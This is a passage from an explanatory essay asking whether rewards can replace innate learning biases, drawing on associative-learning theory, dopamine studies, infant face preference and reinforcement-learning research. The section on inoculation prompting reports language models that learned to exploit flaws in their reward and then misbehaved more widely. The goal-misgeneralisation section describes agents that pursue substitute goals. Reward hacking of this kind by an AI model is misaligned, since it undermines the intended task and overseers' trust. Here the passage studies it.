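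One test of strong mitigation gave a planner a second component that adjusts its reward while it acts. In a small world much like the bird's, this helped when the learner had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better by looking further ahead, and at a depth of 11 steps its behaviour was optimal. The approach also worked in the board game Othello, where the adjustable reward gave a weight to each square. Adjusting the reward could nearly double the time per move at a given depth and breadth of search, but among players with the same total time, those that used some of it to adjust the reward did better.

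The benefit was less reliable when the planner had to learn how its environment works. In a simulated taxi task, the most useful reward changed with the situation. A component that learned when to switch between rewards did well if the planner already had a correct model but poorly if the planner was still learning one, possibly because the planner's response to each reward kept changing.

Weak mitigation is enough for an animal's innate rewards, because the search is spread over many generations and each individual inherits the result without spending any of its own time on it. Engineers have to run the search themselves, even now that language models write the candidate rewards. *R²E* (2026) gives language models separate roles in proposing novel rewards, cautiously refining existing ones and recombining the best so far. But each candidate must still be tested on a learner, as *EvoNav*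 (2026) explains for robot navigation, and *RF-Agent* (2026) acknowledges that its more efficient search still requires repeated training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead estimates how a change in reward would affect a simplified stand-in for the learner, and uses this to derive a rule for adjusting rewards that works with any learner.

### Rewards that suit a new body

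The best reward depends on the learner, but a reward that helps one learner can also help a different one. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a neural network with memory to compute rewards from everything that had happened so far in a life. Over many simulated lives, they adjusted this network to increase the total score per life. Each life began with a random policy, so only the reward function carried knowledge from one life to the next.

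One of their worlds contains three objects, whose values change between lives but not within them. Object A may be worth anything from −1 to 1, B is never worth more than 0, and C is never worth less than 0. The reward that emerged led each new learner to try A and C, then return to whichever was better, and discouraged it from visiting B. Performance was much worse when the reward could not depend on the learner's history.

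Zheng and colleagues then changed the learner by swapping left with right and up with down, adding four diagonal moves, or replacing the learning rule with Q-learning. The reward still helped in all three cases because it was given for changes in the world, regardless of which action caused them. They compared the reward with two methods, RL² and MAML, that pass on learned behaviour instead. Both did badly when the directions were swapped, and neither could be used with extra moves or a different learning rule.

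With the original body, however, RL² did better than the learned reward. Both methods that passed on behaviour performed well from the start, while a learner that inherited only the reward began by acting at random. The wired infant has a similar head start. But if someone crossed the nerves that move the eyes left and right, its reflex would turn its eyes away from faces, whereas the rewarded infant could learn the new controls.

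A reward may transfer less well to a new environment than to a new body. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards to attach to four simple events in grid puzzles: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. On a puzzle not used in the search, the selected reward raised the average success rate during training from 0.4 to 46 per cent. A hand-designed reward tied to the specific key and locked door that mattered in that puzzle reached 77 per cent.

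Metoyer also added an action that satisfied all of the learner's drives at once, and trained new learners with the selected reward on one of the original puzzles. Their average success rate was 14 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the action. The search had never included such a shortcut, so it could not favour rewards that were robust to it. Metoyer (2026) had already tested a similar shortcut in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, and found that learners failed even though solving the puzzle was still the best policy under their reward.

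### Doing well without the missing ability

Behaviour can differ greatly even when the score is high. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in the middle. The room is two squares long, and the learner can't tell which square it is on. Worms appear alternately in two corners, and the short route between them goes through the room. With the fitness reward, the learner kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 0.014 worms per step.

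The best reward penalised the learner for being in places where its model made poor predictions, with a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. This reward is learner-dependent because it depends on the errors of the learner's own model. With it, the learner began to walk round the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, more than six times as many as before and within 1 per cent of the best possible score for any learner that avoids the room. Nearly the same reward also worked in a world without a dark room, where a fan blew the learner back and its model misjudged the wind.

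The penalty did not give the learner a sense of where it was in the dark. A learner with that sense could take the short way through the room, so the two would end up behaving differently even if they ate equally well. If a new wall blocked the way round, the learner with that sense could still get through the room, while the one that had learned to avoid the room would probably be stuck on one side.

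## Can reward reproduce a bias in which cues are learned about?

A bias in what an animal learns about can also stay hidden until the animal's surroundings change. Suppose two rats see a light and hear a tone before every meal. One learns mostly about the light, and the other learns equally about both. Both rats come to expect food when the light and tone appear together, so their behavior differs only when one cue appears alone.

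The rats differ in associability, the learning rate for a particular cue. Whether a reward could substitute for that difference depends largely on whether the animal ever encounters the cues separately.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, comes before an outcome, such as food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that each trial changes the value V of every cue present by

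ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the highest value the outcome can support, and it acts as the reward. ΣV is the sum of the values of all cues present, αᵢ is the associability of cue i, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The bracketed term is the prediction error. The rule is much like temporal-difference learning without the term for later rewards, but several cues contribute to one prediction and share one error.

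The shared error explains an effect called *blocking*. Suppose a light has come before food so often that its value has reached λ, and a tone now sounds with it. The error is zero, so the animal learns nothing about the tone, even though food follows it every time.

Two later theories let associability change with experience. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 theory, animals come to attend to the cues that predict best. *The mathematics behind MAC1975* gives the learning rule, in which each cue has its own error, λ − Vᵢ, instead of a shared one. According to *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, a cue's associability rises if its own error is smaller than the error of the prediction from the other cues, and otherwise falls.

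Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed almost the reverse, that a cue loses associability once the animal can accurately predict its consequences. In the version in *The ecology of human fear*, a cue's associability equals the size of the prediction error on the previous trial. Both theories could be partly right, and *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* mentions hybrid models that combine them.

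Psychologists were therefore already debating a version of the reduction question. When an animal learns little from an experience, either the cue or the outcome may have lost its ability to produce learning. Schmajuk and Moore describe the theories of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall as locating this change in the cue, whereas Rescorla and Wagner locate it in the outcome.

### A single cue

With one cue, reward can imitate any associability. Suppose a rat had an associability of α′ for a light, and removing the bias leaves it with α. The reward that restores the original learning is

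λ′ = V + (α′/α)(λ − V)

because αβ(λ′ − V) then equals α′β(λ − V), which is the change that the biased rat would have made.

Let α be 0.1, α′ 0.3, and β and λ both 1. On the first trial V is 0, so the reward has to be 3, and V rises to 0.3. On the second trial the reward has to be 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.4, which raises V to 0.51, and on the third it has to be 1.98. If the food fails to arrive on the third trial, the reward has to be 0.51 − 3 × 0.51 = −1.02 instead, so the replacement rat has to be punished when the biased rat would only have received no reward.

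This reward is learner-dependent because it contains V. A history-dependent reward can have the same effect if it can calculate V from an exact record of every trial. An environment reward can't. A constant reward of 3 produces the right first step but then drives V towards 3, and a constant reward of 1 leads to the right final value but takes more than three times as many trials to get close to it.

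The formula also works when associability changes from trial to trial. In Pearce and Hall's model, a rat that has found the same food after a light for weeks has an associability for the light close to zero. If the food changes, the rat learns almost nothing on the first trial and starts learning on the second. To make an ordinary learner behave like this, the reward on the first changed trial has to equal V, as if the food were still the same. The formula fails only if α is zero, because no reward can change an estimate that never updates.

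### Two cues that always appear together

The biased rat now has an associability of 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the tone, and the unbiased rat has 0.2 for each. The two cues always appear together, and β and λ are again 1.

| Trials | Biased rat: light | Biased rat: tone | Sum | Unbiased rat: light | Unbiased rat: tone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
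| 2 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.784 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.784 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No reward can give the unbiased rat values of 0.75 and 0.25. On every trial, the values of both cues change by the same amount, 0.2 × (λ − ΣV). They start equal, so they stay equal whatever λ is on any trial. A reward of 1.5 would bring the light's value to 0.75, but it would bring the tone's to 0.75 as well. This holds even if the reward depends on the rat's age, its whole past or the two values themselves, because there is still only one reward per trial and it affects both cues equally.

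The sums in the table are the same for both rats on every trial, so if we only test the light and tone together, the rats behave the same throughout learning without any change in reward. They differ only at the fourth level of equivalence, behaviour in new situations, where the light alone has a learned value of 0.75 for one rat and 0.5 for the other.

The proof extends beyond Rescorla and Wagner's rule to the other two theories, because two cues that start with the same value and associability, always appear together and follow the same learning rule can never differ. In Mackintosh's theory, reward could steer attention towards either cue if their starting values were slightly unequal, say 0.02 for the light and 0.01 for the tone. A reward of 1 would make the light the slightly better predictor, so the light would gain associability. A reward of 0 would make the tone the better predictor,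 and the tone would gain associability instead. In both cases, the reward would only amplify a difference that existed before the first trial.

### Reward sets the size of the step and the learner sets its direction

The same argument applies to any learner whose value estimate is a weighted sum of features. After each experience, the weight of feature i changes by

Δwᵢ = αᵢφᵢδ

where φᵢ is the strength of the feature, αᵢ is its learning rate and δ is the prediction error. The reward appears only in δ, which multiplies every change alike. It can make the whole step larger, smaller or negative, but it can't make one weight rise more relative to another. For the biased rat, each step goes in the direction (0.3, 0.1), and for the unbiased rat in the direction (0.2, 0.2).

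The infant could not learn to prefer the middle of three spots because no weights would have produced that preference. The unbiased rat has a different limit. It can hold the values 0.75 and 0.25, but no reward will lead it to learn them while the light and tone always appear together.

The obstacle disappears if the animal experiences the cues separately. Suppose the light sometimes appears alone with a reward of 0.75, the tone sometimes appears alone with a reward of 0.25, and the pair still brings a reward of 1. The errors are all zero only when the light's value is 0.75 and the tone's is 0.25, so the unbiased rat settles on those values. An environment reward is enough for this if the world presents the light and the tone separately. If it doesn't, a reward can help only by getting the animal to separate them itself, for instance by looking away from the light.

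### Rewards that agree on everything the learner meets

A more general argument covers learners of any kind, including large neural networks. Take two reward functions that pay the same for everything that happens in training but would pay differently in some situation that never arises. Train two copies of the same learner, one with each reward function, and use the same random numbers for both:

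1. The copies start out identical, so they take the same first action and reach the same state.
2. They receive the same reward, so they make the same update and are still identical.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so they finish training identical.

The two identical learners therefore also behave identically in the new situation, even though the two reward functions would give different rewards there. If two different learners go through the same training and then behave differently in the new situation, the reward can't be the cause.

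The best-known illustration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so rewarding the agent for reaching the end would have produced exactly the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually went past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example.

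Even within the same agent, the actor, which chose actions, and the critic, which estimated value, generalised differently. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. In levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although both learned from the same rewards.

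Changing the learning algorithm can also change what the agent pursues. In the game studied in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the displaced coin in 59 per cent of levels, barely more than the 56 per cent for a baseline agent used to measure how often a player gets the coin in passing. An agent with a different algorithm learned to go for the coin without any reward information in the new levels. However, this agent kept learning from the new levels, so it differed from the standard agent in experience as well as algorithm.

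### Colour, shape and the order of learning

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments closely parallels the case of the light and tone. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned more about colour than about shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, sometimes with one goal and sometimes with two in succession, and then tested each agent on pairs of objects. In both studies the rewarded object always had both its features during training, so the reward favoured neither feature. The opposite results must therefore come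 from differences in the networks, the objects or how the mazes displayed them.

Brown and Young then modelled the agents with a rule inspired by Rescorla and Wagner, in which the goal's features and a fixed set of saliencies determine the direction of each update. A single number, which depends on how much the agent already values the goal, determines the update's size. Suppose shape has three times the learning rate of colour, the agent starts neutral and no feature affects another. Training on a red cross then gives a black cross three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring one quarter, the same split as between the light and the tone.

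The agents also showed something like blocking. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, they learned much less about its new feature than they would have otherwise. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. All the agents used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm.

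### Changing the experience instead of the reward

The remedies for goal misgeneralisation mostly work by separating cues that occurred together in training, like presenting the light and tone separately. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents found coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth.

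*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute may not be enough. Suppose such levels make up a share p of the training levels, and no level gives a total reward above 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute then scores at most p below the best possible average, so training that stops once an agent is within p of that average can stop at this one. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training failed to teach the intended goal until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1 per cent did.

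They then tried training methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that pursues the wrong goal does badly on the levels that separate the goals, so it sees more of them. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. When there were none, it worked only if it could create some by editing other levels. The reward for each game stayed the same throughout.

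Recent work on language models comes closer to blocking by adding a cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on text with an unwanted trait, under an instruction that asked for the trait. Without the instruction, the trained models showed less of the trait than after ordinary training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains that the instruction already makes the unwanted response likely, leaving less of the training signal to change the model's general tendencies. Similarly, in blocking, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food has no prediction error from which to learn about a tone added to the light.

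*Inoculation Prompting* tested only supervised training, in which a model learns from examples, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment that used rewards. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward then misbehaved badly in other ways. A prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, even when the models still learned the exploits. Similar prompts can bring unwanted behaviour back later, so the original prompt may tie the behaviour to a context instead of removing it. The prompt is an extra input, so this isn't a case of the same learner with a different reward.

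### Taste and illness, light and shock

The classic animal example comes from Garcia and Koelling's *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). Rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. Some then became ill from radiation or an injection, and others received a shock to the feet. When the researchers later tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

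A single associability for each cue can't produce this result. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, two cues that start at zero and always appear together end up with values in the ratio of their associabilities, whatever the outcome. If illness makes the taste three times as aversive as the light, shock must do so too. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, makes the same point in psychological terms. The reversal rules out the explanations that tastes are more noticeable and that illness is a stronger punishment, so the bias has to depend on the combination of cue and outcome.

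The original experiment had no control groups, and critics suggested that shock and illness might merely change which cues rats react to. Domjan and Van Miller found that this does happen for a short time: rats that had just been shocked were wary of unfamiliar lights and noises, and rats that were ill were wary of unfamiliar tastes. To rule out this explanation, they gave each rat one cue and one outcome on the first day and the other outcome on the second, so that all the conditioned rats had experienced both shock and illness. They tested the rats four days later.

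| Cue | Paired with illness | Paired with shock |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

Adult rats might have learned from ordinary life that illness tends to follow food. Domjan and Gemberling therefore tested rats one day after birth, using a texture in place of the light because the pups' eyes were still closed. They found the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that the rats had learned the bias. (The evidence is narrower than the fame of the effect suggests. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design, several of them his own, and other researchers have managed to teach rats to avoid a taste paired with shock under quite different conditions.)

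A reward that depends on the pairing of cue and outcome could replace this bias in Domjan and Miller's experiment. Each rat received only one cue before the outcome, so the reward could be −1 for illness after a taste or shock after a light, and 0 for illness after a light or shock after a taste. Computing it would require a record of the cue, because illness takes time to develop. With this reward, a rat with no bias would learn what the real rats learned.

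But this reward contains the same four-entry table as the associabilities, so it renames the bias more than it explains it. It also has the strange implication that a rat would have no reason to press a lever that cut short an illness following a light, because that illness carries no penalty. A rat that dislikes illness but rarely links it to lights would press the lever. An experiment could check which of the two real rats resemble.

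Even this reward fails in Garcia and Koelling's original experiment, because the taste, light and noise came together and a single illness followed. The reward would have to be −1 for the taste and 0 for the light at the same moment, but it is only one number. By the two-cue proof, a rat with equal associabilities would come to avoid the taste and the light equally. Giving the taste a permanently higher associability would reproduce the result for illness but predict the wrong result for shock.

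Someone could still propose two separate rewards, with illness training a circuit that receives tastes and shock training a circuit that receives sights and sounds. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) suggested something similar after finding the same reversal with the flavour and size of food pellets. They concluded that learning depends on the signals for the cue and the outcome coming together in the brain. Two such circuits could produce the right behaviour, but the wiring that determines which cues each reward can reach would be the bias.

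### Does the brain signal learning rate separately from reward?

A brain signal for how much to learn, separate from the signal for how good an outcome was, would be evidence that learning rates are a real mechanism and not just another way to describe rewards. The obvious place to look for one is dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists think carries the prediction error.

Recordings of dopamine can't easily settle the question, because an estimate changes by the learning rate times the prediction error, and a larger signal could reflect an increase in either. The same ambiguity lets a reward mimic the associability of a single cue. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* describes evidence that the brain scales its prediction errors to how variable the rewards are, which would make the learning rate part of the error signal.

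Negative prediction errors can distinguish extra reward from a higher learning rate. If the error is −0.2, an extra reward of 0.3 changes it to +0.1, so the learner raises its estimate instead of lowering it, whereas doubling the learning rate makes the learner lower its estimate by twice as much.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) applied this idea to thirsty mice that heard a tone and received sweetened water a second later. The mice gradually learned to lick before the water arrived, which let them collect it sooner. In the paper's model, the error reflects how quickly a mouse collects the water compared with how quickly it expected to. A mouse that licks in advance is already collecting the water about as quickly as it can, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected and the error tends to be negative. The error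 tends to be positive when a mouse does not lick in advance.

The researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six only on trials when they had not. The first group ended up licking less in advance than the second, although the extra dopamine should have encouraged advance licking in the first group if it acted as a reward. The result fits a learning rate that amplified the negative errors.

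Stronger and longer stimulation had the opposite effect. Mice that received it after licking in advance licked more, as if it were a reward or a positive error. Coddington and colleagues point out that many experiments use stimulation this strong, three to five times the natural response, so earlier evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may partly reflect unnaturally strong stimulation. Their groups of mice were small, and their interpretation relies on their model of which trials have negative errors.

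Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn that a tone predicted sugar water, while those that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the 600-second group, and mice that learned about shocks showed the same proportional effect.

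Both groups heard the same tone and received the same sugar water, and both ended up licking about equally often in response to the tone. A reward ten times as large could speed up early learning, but it would also raise the final value tenfold. To match the results at every stage, the reward would have to shrink as the mouse learned, as in the formula for a single cue. A learning rate that depends on the time since the last reward is a simpler explanation. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which each reward prompts the animal to work out which cues came before it, and they see their results as a challenge to all trial-based theories of learning.

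Neither study found a signal that favours one cue over another. A learning-rate signal that reaches every cue on a trial equally can't direct learning towards a light rather than a tone. A reward can't either, because both change only the size of the learning step. *The ecology of human fear* cites activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that tracks Pearce and Hall's associability in both rodents and people. But associability depends on the total error of the previous trial, so it is also the same for two cues that have always appeared together. For a newborn rat to connect illness with taste and not with texture, those two connections would need different learning rates.

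## Can a reward for looking replace a built-in bias of attention?

A rat that learns equally fast about a light and a tone can't learn to value one more than the other if the two always appear together. But it can separate them by looking away from the light, and it can learn to do this through reward. A reward for looking might therefore replace a built-in bias of attention, if the animal controls where its attention goes and the reward arrives in time.

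### Attention as an action

If only final behaviour has to match, a reward for looking can often replace a bias in overt attention, because turning the eyes is an action like any other. "Turn left" has its own value estimate, and an environment reward can depend on where the eyes end up.

Covert attention works more like a separate learning rate for each cue. Suppose an infant keeps its eyes on a dot while a face appears to the left and a toy to the right. If the infant's wiring makes it learn more about the face, no reward can replace that bias as long as the face and toy always appear together, as with the light and the tone.

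The answer is different if the infant can shift its covert attention at will. "Favour the left" is then an internal action with its own value estimate, and the reward that teaches it doesn't have to depend on the infant's internal state. Suppose the infant gets a taste of sugar whenever the face on the left blinks and the infant kicks in response. Favouring the left helps it notice blinks and get more sugar, so an ordinary environment reward teaches it to attend to the face. The reward has to depend on the infant's internal state only when shifting attention doesn't affect what the infant does.

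### Before the first reward

No reward could direct the first glance of an infant that learns where to look from rewards, or of any other learner that works by trial and error. If such a learner prefers faces before it has seen one, the preference must come from something other than reward.

This argument does not apply to a planner that knows its reward function before it acts, like the simulated bird that looked up the reward for every action while it planned. A planner that knew faces were worth 1 could turn to the first face it ever met. But it would have to recognise a blur at the edge of its view as a face and predict which eye movement would bring the face to the centre. An infant with a built-in bias needs the same face detector and the same map of eye movements, so the reward function would replace only the link between them.

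Learning may also begin before birth. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* mentions a computer model in which patterns generated inside the brain influence a newborn's bias towards faces. A preference formed this way would exist before the newborn saw a real face, but the built-in bias would then lie in whatever produces the patterns.

### What newborns do

*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) reviews the experiments that test this argument most directly. An experimenter slowly moves a head-shaped card in an arc around a newborn and measures how far the infant's eyes and head follow it.

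| Study | Age | Followed a drawn face further than | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975 | median 9 minutes | scrambled faces and a blank outline | – |
| Maurer and Young, 1983 | newborn | a severely scrambled face (eyes only) | a moderately scrambled face; head turns |
| Johnson and colleagues, 1991, 24 infants | mean 37 minutes | a scrambled face and a blank outline | – |
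| Johnson and colleagues, 1991, 41 infants | 15 to 69 minutes | rearranged features; three squares in an upside-down face pattern (eyes only) | three squares in a face pattern; head turns |

In the group of 24, the infants' eyes followed the face through an average of 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank outline through 21. Adding scrambled features to the outline thus increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face added another 8. The effect of arrangement on eye movements is small but has held up in several samples, whereas the effect on head turns has not.

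Nine minutes is long enough to learn something, since it contains more than 2,000 of the quarter-second steps in Triesch and colleagues' simulation, and with a learning rate of 0.1, ten rewarded glances would bring a value estimate to 65 per cent of its final level. But the delivery staff and experimenters in the 1975 study wore masks that covered part of their faces. The preference was also no stronger in older infants in the group of 41, and it was weaker in older infants in another group tested on the second day of life.

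The test leaves a small gap in the argument, because a very fast learner could pick up the habit of following a face during the test. Newborns can't follow a moving object smoothly, so they wait until it has moved about 10 degrees and then turn their eyes to it. Following a face through 48 degrees takes about five such turns, and each one brings the face back into view. The score uses the largest turn to each side, not the first, so it could reflect this learning. Larger samples don't necessarily help. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, tested 130 newborns, but at an average age of 33 hours. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, used newly hatched chicks because researchers can test them before they have seen any face.

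After birth, the preference depends on the infant's age and the test. When a chair slowly rotated infants away from a face, those of about five weeks still turned further to keep it in view, but those of ten weeks did not. When the infants only had to look at pictures, the five-week-olds showed no preference and the ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Morton and Johnson therefore propose two mechanisms. CONSPEC, present at birth, contains a rough specification of a face and turns the infant towards anything that fits it. CONLERN learns what faces look like from whatever the infant sees, and influences looking from about two months. Neither mechanism needs a reward, and Morton and Johnson warn that by "preference" they don't mean motivated interest. A reward that gradually taught infants to look at faces would not explain why one preference fades as another appears.

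Researchers still disagree about what CONSPEC detects. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* suggests that newborns have no specific face detector, and that faces combine several properties newborns prefer, such as having more elements in the upper half than the lower. Morton and Johnson themselves found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn eyesight attracted far more attention than a face. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that newborns show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that no single property explains the results. The outcome hardly matters for the question of reduction, because a general visual preference present at the first sight of a face also precedes the first reward for seeing one.

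An experiment on monkeys is a more serious challenge. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks but played with them several times a day. Unlike normally raised monkeys, these macaques did not look preferentially at faces, and Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara, in *Face processing in animal models*, note that Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces did prefer them. They add that long deprivation may itself make development abnormal. If monkeys have something like CONSPEC and it fades within weeks, as in human infants, a test after months of deprivation could easily miss it.

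### A reward for getting better at predicting

The argument about first glances doesn't apply to infants who have had time to learn, and the case for reward is strongest there. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, put a learner in the middle of a virtual room, where it could only turn to look in different directions. Plain spheres surrounded it. Some stayed still, moved back and forth or drifted at random. Others behaved like animals or people, chasing each other, approaching objects, imitating each other or playing peekaboo with the learner. The spheres had no faces or limbs, so the learner could distinguish them only by how they moved.

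The learner built a model that predicted the spheres' movements. Its reward was the error of an older version of the model, formed by averaging past versions, minus the error of the current version. A sphere that moves back and forth soon gives almost no reward, because both versions predict it well. A sphere that moves at random gives little reward, because both predict it equally badly. If the older version's error for a chase is 4 and the current version's is 3, watching the chase gives a reward of 1.

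Kim and colleagues compared this reward with other kinds of curiosity, using eight animate behaviours. They counted a learner as indifferent if it divided its attention much as a randomly turning learner would, and as fixated if it watched random motion far more than the randomly turning learner would.

| What the reward was for | Indifferent | Fixated on random motion |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over an average of past models | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
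| Improvement over the previous model | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among several models | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A general reward can therefore produce attention to animate things even if its definition doesn't refer to them, although most of the general rewards that Kim and colleagues tried did not. The successful one depends on the learner, because it is calculated from the errors of the learner's own model. It also produces no preference for animate things at the start, so it can't explain what newborns do in their first hour.

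The learner often watched the animate spheres most in an early burst, then watched them less as its predictions improved. Similarly, Morton and Johnson report that five-month-old infants no longer preferred a still drawing of a face but did prefer one whose features moved. A reward that runs out when the face becomes predictable would fit this, but it would not explain a lifelong interest in familiar people.

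The learner acquired its bias towards animate things, but it also had help from a built-in division of the world into things that act. It received the positions of the objects in view instead of an image, and its model had a separate part for each group of spheres that affected one another. Kim and colleagues had first tried a single network for all the spheres, but it failed.

### A built-in signal for hands

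In real video, finding the things that act is the hard part. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program designed to learn to recognise hands without anyone labelling them. Hands matter to infants but vary greatly in appearance and don't stand out in an image. The program had a built-in sensitivity to "mover" events, in which something moves into a still part of the image and leaves it changed, as when a hand picks up a cup but not when a person walks past.

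Whenever the program detected a mover event, it treated that part of the image as an example of a hand. About 65 per cent of these examples really were hands. The researchers compared this signal with several that were less specific:

| How the program chose 2,500 image regions | Share containing hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
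| Visual salience | 0.5% |
| Likelihood of containing any object | 0.2% |

At first the program recognised only 2 per cent of all hands, mostly ones grasping something, but when it identified a hand it was right 97 per cent of the time. It then followed those hands as they moved and learned which body parts usually surround them. After three rounds it did nearly as well as a program trained on labelled hands. It also used mover events to learn to judge where people were looking, because people tend to look at an object as they reach for it. For each event, the program stored the person's face and the direction from the face to the hand. It became almost as accurate as adults at judging gaze in new faces, although it relied on a ready-made face detector.

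The program receives no reward, but a reward could probably teach it about hands. If a learner got a reward of 1 for each mover event it saw, it would learn to predict from appearance where such events were likely, and would assign a high value to hands about to grasp something. Gaze is harder, because the program learns an exact direction from each event, while a reward only shows whether the direction the learner tried was a good one. With ten possible directions, the learner would need five or six tries on average to find the right one. It could still learn eventually, as the simulated infant of Triesch and colleagues did. With or without a reward, something innate has to detect mover events.

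The results of Kim and colleagues and Ullman and colleagues therefore don't refute each other. Kim and colleagues gave their learner the objects and let it discover which were interesting, while Ullman and colleagues started from raw video and supplied a clue to what was interesting. Neither group tested whether a learner rewarded for learning progress could find hands in raw video. Ullman and colleagues also leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early.

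Gaze following itself gives no reason to reject a reward account. Researchers have not found it in newborns, according to *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, so there is no preference to explain before the first reward. Movement does seem to help people learn it. In *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following*, Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues (2022) studied eight people who had gained their sight after treatment for cataracts present from birth. After watching videos of a man turning his head, the participants were more accurate at judging where he was looking in a photograph.

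### Snakes and spiders

More than a third of adults strongly dislike spiders and snakes, according to *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, and few of them have ever been bitten. One explanation is that the fear itself is innate, which would make the sight of a snake a built-in penalty. Another is preparedness theory, which *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* traces to the psychologist Martin Seligman. On this theory, people quickly learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors, and are slow to unlearn that fear. This amounts to a high learning rate for one pairing of cue and outcome, as with taste and illness in rats.

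A simpler proposal is that only attention is biased. Snakes and spiders attract attention, so when something frightening happens, a child is more likely to have noticed a snake than the flower beside it. The fear system then treats the snake and the flower alike. Suppose a child notices a snake on 60 per cent of occasions and a flower on 20 per cent, learns only about what it notices, and has a learning rate of 0.1. After ten equally frightening encounters with each, its fear of snakes averages 46 per cent of the maximum and its fear of flowers 18 per cent. After a hundred, its fear of snakes averages over 99 per cent and its fear of flowers 87 per cent. A bias of attention can therefore produce a large difference in fear if frightening encounters are rare, but the difference shrinks as they accumulate.

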